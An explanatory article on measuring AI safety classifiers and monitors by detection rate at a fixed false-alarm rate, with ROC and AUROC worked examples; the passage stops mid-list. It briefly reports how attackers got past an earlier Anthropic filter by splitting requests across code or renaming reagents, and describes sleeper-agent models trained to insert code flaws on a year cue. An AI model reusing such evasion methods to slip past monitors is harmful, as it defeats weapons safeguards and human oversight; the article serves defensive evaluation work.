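# Evaluating AI safety classifiers by detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

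## What a safety classifier does and how its errors are counted

A safety classifier scores text, a language model's internal activations, or an AI agent's actions for harm, and flags anything that scores above a threshold. AI companies run these classifiers alongside their chatbots because training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests does not stop determined attackers. A classifier can miss a harmful case or raise an alarm over a harmless one. Its measured performance depends on how evaluators count these two errors and what they divide the counts by.

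Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbots, built a filter of this sort to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the version made for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In every exchange, it reads the user's prompt together with the model's answer while the model is still writing. An earlier version checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through the functions of a computer program, or by having the model call reagents "food flavorings", so that neither the prompt nor the answer looked harmful on its own.

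The newer filter works in two stages. A classifier that uses very little compute screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a slower one, which is a language model. The system then adds the two scores, weighting the first by 0.55 and the second by 0.45, and refuses the exchange if the total is too high. In a month-long shadow deployment (a trial on live traffic whose verdicts do not reach users), the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

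### What the classifiers read

Many safety classifiers are guard models, which are language models trained or prompted to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 3 is a well-known public one, and ShieldGemma, MD-Judge and Aegis are others. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), which uses all four as baselines, notes that they work from the raw text alone. The second stage of Anthropic's filter is also a guard model.

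The first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a language model computes internally as it processes text. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or piece of a word), compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate language model. Google also now runs probes in user-facing versions of Gemini. They draw on findings from *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, in which Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

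An AI agent runs code, fetches web pages and changes files, so it may do harm through its actions rather than its text. Detectors for agents therefore read the record of tool calls. According to *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), these monitors take in each tool's name, arguments and result, and score either each step or the full sequence of steps, called the trajectory. ChainWatch, one of the monitors it lists, matches the sequence of calls against the six stages of a typical attack.

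*AgentHazard* (2026) suggests how much a classifier can miss when it doesn't see the actions. The benchmark breaks harmful tasks into steps that each look innocent. None of the four guard models tested flagged more than 5% of the tasks when given only the first step. Given the text of every step, Llama Guard 3 flagged 27%, and the other three models, which were different sizes of Qwen3Guard, flagged between 15% and 17%. The largest Qwen3Guard did no better than the smallest, which suggests that the problem was the training data rather than the size of the model.

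These categories can overlap. For instance, *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) scores an agent's trajectory from the model's internal states, so its detector is a probe applied to agents.

### Score, threshold and operating point

Nearly all of these systems give each case *x* a score *s(x)*, then flag the case if *s(x)* > *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold, and let it through otherwise. In the probes of Kramár and colleagues, a function maps the raw output to the range from 0 to 1 before the comparison with *τ*. A score of 0.8 on such a scale need not mean an 80% chance of harm.

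Training fixes the score, but the operator can change the threshold at any time. The small text classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) gives separate scores for seven categories of harm, each with a default threshold of 0.5, which the operator can change without retraining. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a safety filter for prompts in Bangla, has two settings that apply different thresholds to the same scores. One refuses any prompt with an unsafe score of 0.43 or more. The other refuses at 0.35 or more, which catches more unsafe prompts but also causes more false alarms.

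Each threshold produces an operating point, which is a pair of numbers: the share of harmful cases flagged and the share of harmless cases flagged. Lowering the threshold never lowers either number, because every case that was flagged before is still flagged. Plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives the ROC curve. Asking how good a classifier is without naming a threshold means asking about a whole family of filters, although the operator will run only one of them.

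What happens to a flagged case is a separate decision. The system can refuse, as Anthropic's does after its second stage, or it can run a second check or queue the case for a human reviewer. *BanglaVeilGuard* sends a prompt to review when it falls short of the refusal threshold but the classifier's label is uncertain. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds on one score. The probe passes prompts below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a full language model decides the cases in between. In one configuration, only 8% of prompts went to the language model, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, though the error bars were wide.

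The number of false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens to flagged traffic. Sending 5.5% of all traffic to a second classifier uses some computing time, but refusing that much would make a chatbot very annoying to use.

### The four outcomes

This simplified example uses invented figures for a filter that flags exchanges much more readily than Anthropic's does. The filter checks 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 90 of those and also flags 10,000 harmless ones.

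| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 (false positives, or false alarms) | 989,900 (true negatives) | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,090 | 989,910 | 1,000,000 |

All the basic measures are fractions built from this table.

| Measure | Definition | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | share of harmful cases that are flagged | 90 / 100 | 90% |
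| False-alarm rate | share of harmless cases that are flagged | 10,000 / 999,900 | 1.0% |
| Base rate | share of all cases that are harmful | 100 / 1,000,000 | 0.01% |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are harmful | 90 / 10,090 | 0.9% |
| Flag rate | share of all cases that are flagged | 10,090 / 1,000,000 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy | share of all cases with the right verdict | 989,990 / 1,000,000 | 99.0% |

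A classifier that flags nothing is more accurate than the filter that catches nine harmful exchanges in ten. It gets all 999,900 harmless exchanges right and the 100 harmful ones wrong, so its accuracy is 99.99%, compared with 99.0% for the filter. To exceed 99.99% while still catching 90 harmful exchanges, the filter would have to raise fewer than 90 false alarms in a million exchanges, a false-alarm rate below 0.009%. Accuracy treats every error alike, so a missed request for help with a nerve agent counts as much as wrongly interrupting a chemistry student. When harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones ten thousand to one, accuracy depends almost entirely on how the classifier handles the harmless ones.

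### What each rate divides by

The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the filter flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Neither rate depends on how common harmful cases are. If the filter processes another million harmless exchanges of the same sort, the detection rate stays at 90% and the false-alarm rate at about 1%.

Accuracy and precision are calculated from harmful and harmless exchanges together, so they change with the proportion of each. Suppose someone tests the same filter on 100 harmful and 100 harmless exchanges, and it flags 90 of the harmful ones and 1 of the harmless ones. Its accuracy is 94.5%, while the do-nothing classifier's accuracy drops from 99.99% to 50%. The filter's precision rises from 0.9% to 99%, even though the filter itself hasn't changed. The same pattern occurs with medical tests. *Foundational Statistical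 Principles in Medical Research* describes the within-class rates as generally stable for a given test, whereas the medical counterpart of precision varies with how common the disease is.

Calling these rates "generally stable" needs some care with safety classifiers. A detection rate is an average over the harmful cases that testers collected, and a false-alarm rate is an average over the harmless ones, so both change with the kinds of cases included. For this reason, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), an open guard model, separates false alarms on everyday requests from those on harmless requests that are close to a forbidden topic in subject or wording. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than their small external classifier did, although they had tuned both to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Kramár and colleagues track nine error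 rates separately, five for missed attacks and four for false alarms, including those on long documents and on harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

An easy set of harmless cases can make a classifier look better than it is. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested classifiers that flag harmful tool use by an agent before the tool runs. In the first test, none of the harmless requests involved a dangerous topic, so a classifier could tell them apart from the harmful ones by topic alone. The researchers then had a language model write 296 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, for example to educate or to check facts, and retrained the classifiers with these included. The detection rate was still 98.4% to 100% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. This result is more informative than the first, but the researchers warn that model-written requests built on fixed templates do not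 show how a monitor would perform in deployment.

The denominator also depends on what counts as one case. Anthropic's filter keeps scoring throughout an answer, and a single flag stops the rest of it, so the sensible unit is the whole exchange. The choice is less obvious for agents. Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 1% per step and an agent takes 50 steps to finish a job. If the false alarms are independent, the detector would interrupt about 39% of harmless jobs, which is its false-alarm rate per trajectory.

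The flag rate is the easiest of these quantities to measure, because an operator can count flags without knowing which cases are harmful. Measuring the detection rate requires collecting and labeling harmful cases, and measuring the false-alarm rate requires cases known to be harmless. When harm is rare, the flag rate is a good approximation of the false-alarm rate; in the example above, the two differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Anthropic's researchers relied on this when they set thresholds for several of their systems, adjusting each threshold until the classifier flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats with AI models. The 0.05% measured on live traffic is also a flag rate. It implies that at most about 0.05% of harmless queries were refused, but it does not measure the share of harmful queries caught.

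### Where the terms come from

Much of this vocabulary comes from radar. Engineers in the 1940s needed to know how likely a radar set was to detect an aircraft, and how often it would report one that was not there. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) generalized the problem in *The theory of signal detectability*, where an observer receives a varying voltage and must decide whether it is noise alone or signal plus noise. Psychologists adopted the theory to study perception because hits and false alarms together measure an observer's sensitivity more reliably than hits alone (Acoustics Today, 2021). Medicine's terms come from Jacob Yerushalmy's 1947 work on diagnosis from X-rays. *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques*, the editorial that introduced his article in Public Health Reports (1947), reported some dissent over his findings. "Recall" comes from document search. According to *1949 –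 1959 The dawn of computers*, a history of the field, Allen Kent and colleagues proposed the term in 1955 together with "pertinency", a forerunner of precision.

| Term used here | Statistics | Engineering | Medicine | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | power | probability of detection | sensitivity | recall, true-positive rate |
| False-alarm rate | type I error rate | probability of false alarm | 1 − specificity | false-positive rate |
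| Miss | type II error | miss | false negative | false negative |
| Base rate | prior probability | prior probability | prevalence, pre-test probability | share of positives |
| Precision | 1 − false discovery rate | no common term | positive predictive value | precision |

The false-alarm rate is sometimes confused with the false alarm *ratio*, a term from weather forecasting. The ratio is the share of alarms that turn out to be false, which is 1 minus precision. The filter in the example has a false-alarm rate of 1.0% and a false alarm ratio of 99.1%.

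## The ROC curve and the area under it

An ROC curve shows every operating point of a classifier. Researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the area under it (AUROC). Both can be worked out by hand for a small test set.

### A curve from ten cases

Suppose a classifier has scored five harmful prompts and five harmless ones. When the threshold is so high that the classifier flags nothing, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both zero, so the curve begins in the bottom left corner. Lowering the threshold past a harmful prompt raises the detection rate by a fifth and moves the curve up, while lowering it past a harmless prompt raises the false-alarm rate by a fifth and moves the curve to the right.

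| Threshold just below | Prompt newly flagged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | 20% | 0% |
| 0.90 | harmful | 40% | 0% |
| 0.80 | harmless | 40% | 20% |
| 0.70 | harmful | 60% | 20% |
| 0.60 | harmless | 60% | 40% |
| 0.50 | harmless | 60% | 60% |
| 0.45 | harmful | 80% | 60% |
| 0.40 | harmful | 100% | 60% |
| 0.20 | harmless | 100% | 80% |
| 0.10 | harmless | 100% | 100% |

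The curve ends in the top right corner, where the classifier flags everything. The area under it consists of vertical strips, one for each step to the right. Each strip is 0.2 wide and as tall as the detection rate at that step. The heights are 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0, which add up to 3.6, so the area is 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72.

If a classifier scores every harmful prompt above every harmless one, its ROC curve goes straight up and then straight across, and the area under it is 1. Random scoring gives a curve near the diagonal, with an area of about 0.5.

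If a harmful and a harmless prompt have the same score, the threshold passes both at once and the curve moves diagonally. In the extreme case, a guard model answers only "safe" or "unsafe" and has a single operating point between the curve's two endpoints. The area under the lines joining these three points is (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2, which is 0.945 for a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

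### What the area means

The height of each strip is also the share of harmful prompts that score above one particular harmless prompt. Two of the five harmful prompts score above the harmless prompt at 0.80, three above the one at 0.60, three above the one at 0.50, and all five above each of the last two. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 2 + 3 + 3 + 5 + 5 = 18 of the 25 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt, and 18 / 25 is again 0.72.

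The two calculations agree because they are the same sum. Each strip belongs to one harmless prompt, and its height is the fraction of harmful prompts that outscore that prompt. The area averages these heights, so it equals the chance that a random harmful prompt outscores a random harmless one. A tie counts as half because the diagonal step leaves half of that pair's small rectangle under the curve. The same argument holds for a bigger test set, where the strips are narrower.

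In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained to radiologists what the area under the ROC curve means. They drew on earlier work by Green and Swets on experiments in which an observer gets two stimuli, one of them pure noise, and has to pick out the signal. The area under the observer's ROC curve equals the share of correct picks. The proof assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. In their worked example, one reader rated 109 brain scans from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Comparing every normal scan with every abnormal one gave an area of 0.893.

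### The case for the area

Researchers can report an area without choosing a threshold. This is often an advantage, because a badly set threshold can't make a good classifier look bad. Dodd and Pepe (2003) point out in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression* that the best threshold for a medical test is frequently unknown while the test is still being evaluated, and that it may differ from one setting to another. The same is true of safety classifiers, because operators differ in what they do with flagged cases. The area also depends only on the order of the scores, so researchers can use it to compare a probe with a guard model even if the two produce scores on different scales.

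The base rate doesn't affect the area either, since the area is calculated from the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which don't depend on the base rate. Curves that plot precision against the detection rate do change with the base rate.

The area also makes better use of the data. Every harmful case is compared with every harmless one, so a test with 1,000 of each yields a million comparisons. These overlap, and Hanley and McNeil give a standard error that allows for it:

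SE² = [θ(1 − θ) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − θ²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − θ²)] / (mn)

Here θ is the area, *m* the number of harmful cases and *n* the number of harmless ones. Q₁ is the chance that two random harmful cases both outscore one random harmless case, and Q₂ is the chance that one random harmful case outscores two random harmless ones.

Suppose a detector has an area of 0.90 and its scores for harmful and harmless cases follow normal distributions with equal spread. With 1,000 cases of each kind, Q₁ and Q₂ are both about 0.832, and the standard error of the area is about 0.007. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same detector catches 30% of harmful cases, with a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points, more than six times as large. Most of the extra noise comes from estimating the threshold. Only ten of the 1,000 harmless cases score above it, so a few unusual ones can move it a long way.

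These properties make the area attractive to researchers comparing many designs on modest amounts of data. Machine-learning researchers were already studying it for that purpose in the 1990s, as in Bradley's *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve* (1997).

### Two detectors with the same area

Two invented detectors, each with an area of 0.90, show what the number leaves out.

Detector A gives 80% of harmful cases a score that no harmless case reaches. Scores for the other 20% have the same distribution as scores for harmless cases. A harmful case from the first group always scores higher than a random harmless case, and one from the second group does so half the time, so the area is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. At a false-alarm rate of *t*, the detection rate is 0.8 + 0.2*t*.

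Detector B separates all harmful cases slightly from the harmless ones. Its scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation in both groups, but the harmful average is 1.81 standard deviations higher. In units of that standard deviation, the difference between a random harmful score and a random harmless one has a mean of 1.81 and a standard deviation of √2, so the harmful score is higher 90% of the time. The detection rate at a false-alarm rate of *t* is Φ(1.81 + Φ⁻¹(*t*)), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*.

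To hold false alarms to 1%, B's threshold has to be 2.33 standard deviations above the harmless average. That is also 0.51 above the harmful average, so B catches only 30% of harmful cases. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the threshold rises to 3.09 and B catches 10%.

| False-alarm rate | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80% | 10% |
| 1% | 80% | 30% |
| 5% | 81% | 57% |
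| 10% | 82% | 70% |
| 21% | 84% | 84% |
| 30% | 86% | 90% |
| 50% | 90% | 97% |

B catches more harmful cases than A only at false-alarm rates above about 21%. At that rate, an operator who refused every flagged request would turn away about one harmless request in five. Anthropic's researchers tuned several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations, and at that rate A catches eight times as many harmful cases as B. The areas are equal only because B does better at false-alarm rates too high for practical use. Dodd and Pepe make the same objection to the full area, which counts parts of the curve "in which one would never operate".

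False-alarm rates from 0% to 1% contribute little to the area under the curve because they take up only a hundredth of the plot's width, which is why some researchers draw the curve on logarithmic axes. A detector that caught every harmful case in that range would gain at most 0.01 in area over one that caught none there. With 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless cases, that difference is not much larger than the standard error of the area.

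An area of 0.90 is compatible with almost any detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate. A detector that scores every harmful case just above the same 90% of harmless cases has an area of 0.90, but it catches nothing at any false-alarm rate below 10%. The highest possible detection rate at 1% is about 91%, because the curve can't fall after that point and the area is therefore at least 0.99 times the detection rate there.

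### High areas and low detection rates in practice

Real detectors can come close to the bad extreme. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested several detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. One detector, MTK, follows a prompt through the layers of a language model and compares it with stored examples of harmless and harmful prompts. On Meta's Llama 3, MTK had an area of 0.918 for a family of jailbreaks called SAA, which add a suffix to a harmful request. At a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught 0.2% of the SAA prompts. A detector with normally distributed scores and the same area would have caught more than half. Nearly all the SAA prompts scored higher than most harmless prompts but lower than the few harmless prompts that set the threshold.

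Gaps of this kind were common. Of the 16 combinations of detector and language model tested, 11 had at least one sizable family of attacks for which the area under the curve was 0.85 or more but the detection rate at the 5% threshold was below 20%.

When areas under the curve are close to 1, small differences between them can also correspond to large differences in detection rate. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) fitted probes to 12 small open models in three ways. The average areas were 0.982, 0.975 and 0.962. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probes caught 80%, 71% and 61% of harmful prompts, respectively.

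These curves have ordinary shapes. Normally distributed scores with the same areas would give detection rates of about 74%, 67% and 57%, so most of the spread comes from small differences in area, which have large effects near the top of the scale. By contrast, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters and an area of 0.94 had a detection rate of 30%, while normally distributed scores would give about 45%.

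*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, also reports high areas under the curve. Its combined monitor, which used the model's activations along with observable signals, reached 0.957 on one test set. At a threshold certified to keep false alarms within 5%, however, its detection rate was 64%, below the minimum of 80% that the researchers had set in advance.

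### Crossing curves

A detector whose curve is above another's everywhere is better at every false-alarm rate and has a larger area under its curve. Comparing areas can lead to the wrong choice only if the curves cross, as those of A and B do.

Tehabsim and colleagues compared MTK with a linear probe, a simple kind of activation probe, and averaged the results over 12 families of jailbreaks. The two ROC curves crossed at a false-alarm rate much lower than 21%.

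| Language model | Detector | Area | Caught at 1% | Caught at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | MTK | 0.962 | 17% | 74% |
| Llama 3 | Linear probe | 0.938 | 42% | 68% |
| Mistral | MTK | 0.943 | 16% | 61% |
| Mistral | Linear probe | 0.881 | 29% | 51% |

On both models, MTK has the larger area and catches more at a 5% false-alarm rate, but the probe catches far more at 1%. An operator who chose by area would pick MTK and, at a 1% limit on Llama 3, would get fewer than half as many detections as with the probe.

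These figures are for fixed sets of published attacks, and the thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate are noisy because each depends on a handful of harmless prompts. The researchers warn against reading their comparison as a ranking of detectors. Still, the reversal appears on two language models, and the gap at 1% on Llama 3 is about 24 percentage points, which is hard to explain by noise in the threshold alone.

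### Mixing thresholds: the convex hull

An operator can choose randomly between two thresholds to get a combination of detection and false-alarm rates that no single threshold gives. In the ten-prompt example, a threshold just below 0.70 catches 60% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 20%, and a threshold just below 0.40 catches all of them at a false-alarm rate of 60%. If the operator tosses a fair coin for each prompt, using the strict threshold on heads and the lenient one on tails, both rates average out halfway between those of the two thresholds. The classifier then catches 80% of harmful prompts on average, at an average false-alarm rate of 40%. The best single threshold with a false-alarm rate of 40% catches only 60%.

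The operator can reach any other point on the straight line between the two by changing the coin's odds. If the operator can mix any pair of thresholds, the curve becomes its convex hull, the tightest outline around it that never bends inward. In the example, this raises the area from 0.72 to 0.82. The same method works with two detectors whose curves cross, because the operator can use the coin to choose between detectors as well as between thresholds.

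In practice, the gain from randomizing is often smaller than it looks. With few cases, many dents in the ROC curve are due to chance, and the improvement disappears on new data. Random verdicts also mean that two users who send the same prompt may be treated differently, and that an attacker can resubmit a blocked prompt for another chance of getting it through.

Filling in the dents narrows the range of detection rates that a given area allows. A curve without dents never gets steeper as it moves to the right. If its area is 0.90, its detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate must be between 5% and 81%. Detector A, at 80%, is close to the upper limit.

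### Partial area

One remedy is to measure the area under only the part of the curve that matters. *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve* (McClish, 1989) shows how to compute the area over a limited range of false-alarm rates and estimate its variance. Dividing this partial area by the width of the range gives the average detection rate over that range.

Dodd and Pepe also interpret it in terms of pairs, much like the full area. For false-alarm rates from 0% to 1%, the average detection rate is the chance that a random harmful case outscores a random harmless case drawn from the top-scoring 1% of harmless cases. This excludes the harmless cases that are easy to classify. Detector A gets 80% on this measure and Detector B about 21%, so they are no longer tied.

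The undivided partial areas are awkward to read because even a perfect detector would get only 0.01 over the range from 0% to 1%. A gets 0.0080 and B gets 0.0021. The maximum changes with the width of the range, and MedCalc, a maker of statistical software, notes that this makes raw values impossible to compare across studies that used different widths. McClish rescaled the partial area so that guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. On that scale, A stays at 0.90 and B falls to 0.60.

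Fitting a smooth curve to the scores can reduce noise, but it can also make the estimate badly wrong. Dodd and Pepe simulated a medical test in which 30% of the diseased patients scored far above the healthy ones and the rest were indistinguishable from them. This is the same pattern as Detector A, with a smaller separated group. One method, which assumed the curve had the shape that normally distributed scores produce, underestimated the partial area by 18% for false-alarm rates from 0% to 5%, and by 40% for rates from 0% to 20%. Counting pairs directly gave very little bias but somewhat more noise.

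The partial area fixes the main fault of the full area, which counts performance at false-alarm rates nobody will use. But the evaluator has to choose which range of rates to include. Dodd and Pepe say the choice should depend on how bad a false alarm is and how useful a detection is, and that it differs between settings. They mention 5% as a very low false-alarm rate for cancer screening, which is fifty times the flag rate that Anthropic's researchers aimed for.

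The choice of range can change the average detection rate a great deal. On Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of the SAA jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%, according to Tehabsim and colleagues. Its average detection rate is therefore at most 11% over the range from 0% to 5%, but at least 26% over the range from 0% to 10%. An operator who could tolerate only 5% false alarms would not benefit from the steep rise above 5.4%, even though it raises the average over the wider range.

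## Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate

An evaluator who knows the highest false-alarm rate an operator will accept needs only the detection rate at that limit, not an average over a range of rates. For a limit α, this is the highest detection rate that any threshold achieves while flagging at most a share α of harmless cases. Machine-learning papers usually write it as TPR@FPR, for true-positive rate at a false-positive rate. A result of "40% at 1%" means the classifier caught 40% of the harmful test cases with its threshold set to flag at most 1% of the harmless ones.

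### Computing the rate

The calculation takes four steps:

1. Score all *n* harmless cases and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
2. Multiply *n* by α and round down. The result, *k*, is the number of false alarms the limit allows.
3. Set the threshold *τ* equal to the harmless score in place *k* + 1.
4. Count the harmful cases that score above *τ*, and divide by the number of harmful cases.

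If the limit allows at most *k* false alarms, the threshold is the (*k* + 1)th-highest harmless score, and only cases that score above it are flagged. At most *k* harmless cases can score above this threshold, so the false-alarm rate stays within the limit. Any lower threshold would produce at least *k* + 1 false alarms, which exceeds the limit. With 1,000 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, *k* is 10 and the threshold is the eleventh-highest harmless score.

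In the ten-prompt example, the harmless prompts scored 0.80, 0.60, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.10. A limit of 20% allows one false alarm, so the threshold is 0.60. Three of the five harmful prompts score higher, which gives a detection rate of 60%. A limit of 1% allows no false alarms, so the threshold rises to 0.80 and the detection rate falls to 40%. With only five harmless prompts, a single false alarm is a rate of 20%, so every limit below 20% gives this same result.

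Only the last step uses harmful cases, so an operator can set the threshold from ordinary traffic before collecting any attacks and later test new attacks against the same threshold.

### Ties and bunched scores

Tied scores can make the detection rate jump when the false-alarm limit changes. Suppose a guard model assigns each prompt a whole-number score from 0 to 100, and 50 of 1,000 harmless prompts and 900 of 1,000 harmful ones score exactly 100. A 1% limit allows 10 false alarms, so only prompts scoring above the eleventh-highest harmless score can be flagged. That score is 100, so no prompts are flagged and the detection rate is zero. It stays at zero until the limit reaches 5%, then jumps to at least 90%.

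Two common shortcuts hide this. One is to flag scores equal to the threshold as well as those above it. In the example, that would flag all 50 tied harmless prompts, and the evaluator would report a 90% detection rate "at 1%" for a filter with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The other is to read the detection rate off the straight line across a group of ties on an ROC plot. At a 1% false-alarm rate, that line gives a detection rate of 18%, but an operator could get that result only by flagging a random fifth of the prompts that scored 100.

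The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so scores bunched near 0 and 1 are a problem only when rounding turns them into ties. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, the largest value below 1 is about 0.996, and anything above about 0.998 rounds to 1. The few harmless cases that set a strict threshold often score in this range. Evaluators can avoid these ties by using the log odds, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are about 4.6 for a probability of 0.99 and 9.2 for 0.9999. They have to calculate the log odds from the model's raw outputs, because two probabilities that have both been rounded to 1 can no longer be distinguished.

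### Rare but confident hits

Safety researchers took this measure largely from work on privacy. In a membership inference attack, someone with a trained model guesses whether a particular record, such as a patient's file, was in the training data. A detection is a correct guess that the record was in the data, and a false alarm is an incorrect one.

*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* urged researchers to report the false-alarm rate, as developers of intrusion detection systems do. Accuracy, precision and recall had hidden how often attacks mistook records from outside the training data for training records. The false-alarm rate was high even against a heavily overfitted network, which should be easy to attack.

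*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) proposes judging attacks by their detection rate at false-alarm rates of 0.1% or lower. It compares two imaginary attacks. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both have an accuracy of 50.05% on an even mix of members and non-members, but A completely exposes a few people, while B reveals almost nothing about anyone.

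At a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, Attack A correctly identifies about 0.1% of members, 100 times the false-alarm rate. Attack B flags 50.05% of members and 49.95% of non-members. Acting on only a random sample of B's flags would lower both rates by the same factor, so B would still flag members only 1.002 times as often as non-members.

A real attack was even less useful than Attack B at low false-alarm rates. It guesses that an image was in the training data if the model's error on it is small. Carlini and colleagues tried it on a model trained on 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with another 25,000 held out. The attack was right about 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the smallest errors, where it should have been most reliable. Its accuracy came from images with large errors, since the 1% with the largest errors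 had all been held out.

| Attack on CIFAR-10 models | Accuracy | Caught at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One error threshold for all images | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| A separate threshold for each image | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Confident guesses about unusual images only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| Likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The three older attacks in this table rank in opposite orders by accuracy and by detection rate. The third makes no confident guesses about 90% of images, so it cannot have high accuracy, but it produces few false alarms. Carlini and colleagues designed LiRA for low false-alarm rates, building on a theorem that thresholding the likelihood ratio is the best test at any fixed false-alarm rate. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says LiRA is still widely regarded as the best attack at extremely low false-alarm rates when the attacker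 sees only a model's outputs.

Only the point about false alarms applies to safety classifiers: a detection has little value if the operator can get it only by flagging a large share of harmless cases. An attacker can succeed by exposing one patient in a thousand, even after missing the other 999, but a safety classifier that catches only one dangerous request in a thousand has failed, however high its score for that request. A safety evaluation should therefore use the same measure but expect much higher detection rates.

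### Logarithmic axes

Carlini and colleagues also recommended publishing the whole ROC curve with both axes on a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. If the horizontal axis runs from 0.001% to 100%, false-alarm rates below 1% take up three fifths of the width, compared with a hundredth on a linear scale.

Random guessing still appears as a straight diagonal line, because its two rates are equal. A curve's height above the diagonal shows how many times as often the classifier flags harmful cases as harmless ones, and each tenfold step up the vertical axis multiplies that ratio by ten. A logarithmic scale cannot show zero, so a classifier that catches nothing below some false-alarm rate has no curve there.

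The logarithmic vertical axis suits privacy attacks, where detection rates of 0.1% and 2% are both of interest. It is less helpful for a good safety classifier, because the gap between 90% and 99% has the same height as the gap between 1% and 1.1%. A logarithmic horizontal axis with a linear vertical one shows such a classifier's performance more clearly.

### The sleeper-agent probes

An area under the ROC curve close to 1 can hide a lot, as a well-known set of probes shows. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (MacDiarmid, 2024) reports experiments on models that Anthropic had trained to misbehave on a cue. A model wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024.

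Anthropic's researchers built a probe from two short texts, the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with yes and once with no. They took the difference between the model's activations on the two texts as a direction, and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along that direction. They calculated the false-alarm rate separately for coding questions and ordinary questions, and used the worse of the two. Such probes had areas under the ROC curve above 0.99.

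A researcher with a background in privacy then suggested that people who publish detectors of misaligned behavior should report detection rates at false-alarm rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plot the curve on logarithmic axes. Anthropic's charts had included a close-up of false-alarm rates from 0% to 5%, but readers could not work out the detection rate at 0.1% from it. The reply included a new plot and the missing figures for the probe in the headline chart.

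| False-alarm rate | Sleeper-agent probe | Normal scores with an area of 0.993 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 25.6% | 65% |
| 1% | 89.5% | 87% |
| 5% | 96.8% | 97% |

The last column shows, for comparison, detection rates calculated from the area under the ROC curve of a sister probe, which was built from the question "Are you a helpful AI?" The calculation assumes that scores are normally distributed with equal spread. The calculated and measured rates nearly agree at 1% and 5% false alarms, but at 0.1% the real probe caught fewer than half as many prompts as calculated, probably because a few harmless prompts had unusually high scores. The probe would be an excellent detector for an operator who could accept a 1% false-alarm rate, but at 0.1% it would miss three quarters of the prompts that set off the bad behavior.

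These models may also be unusually easy to monitor. Anthropic's researchers warned that training the behavior into the models may have made it stand out in their activations. The best of 1,000 random directions had an area under the ROC curve of 0.953, which also suggests this. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise raises the possibility that sleeper agents are too simple a test.

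### Reasoning before the verdict

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers of guard models have copied the idea. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, measures how this affects detection at low false-alarm rates by running the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In both cases, the score was the probability the model gave to "Unsafe" as its verdict, relative to "Safe".

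The study covered ten models, most of which the researchers used without further training:

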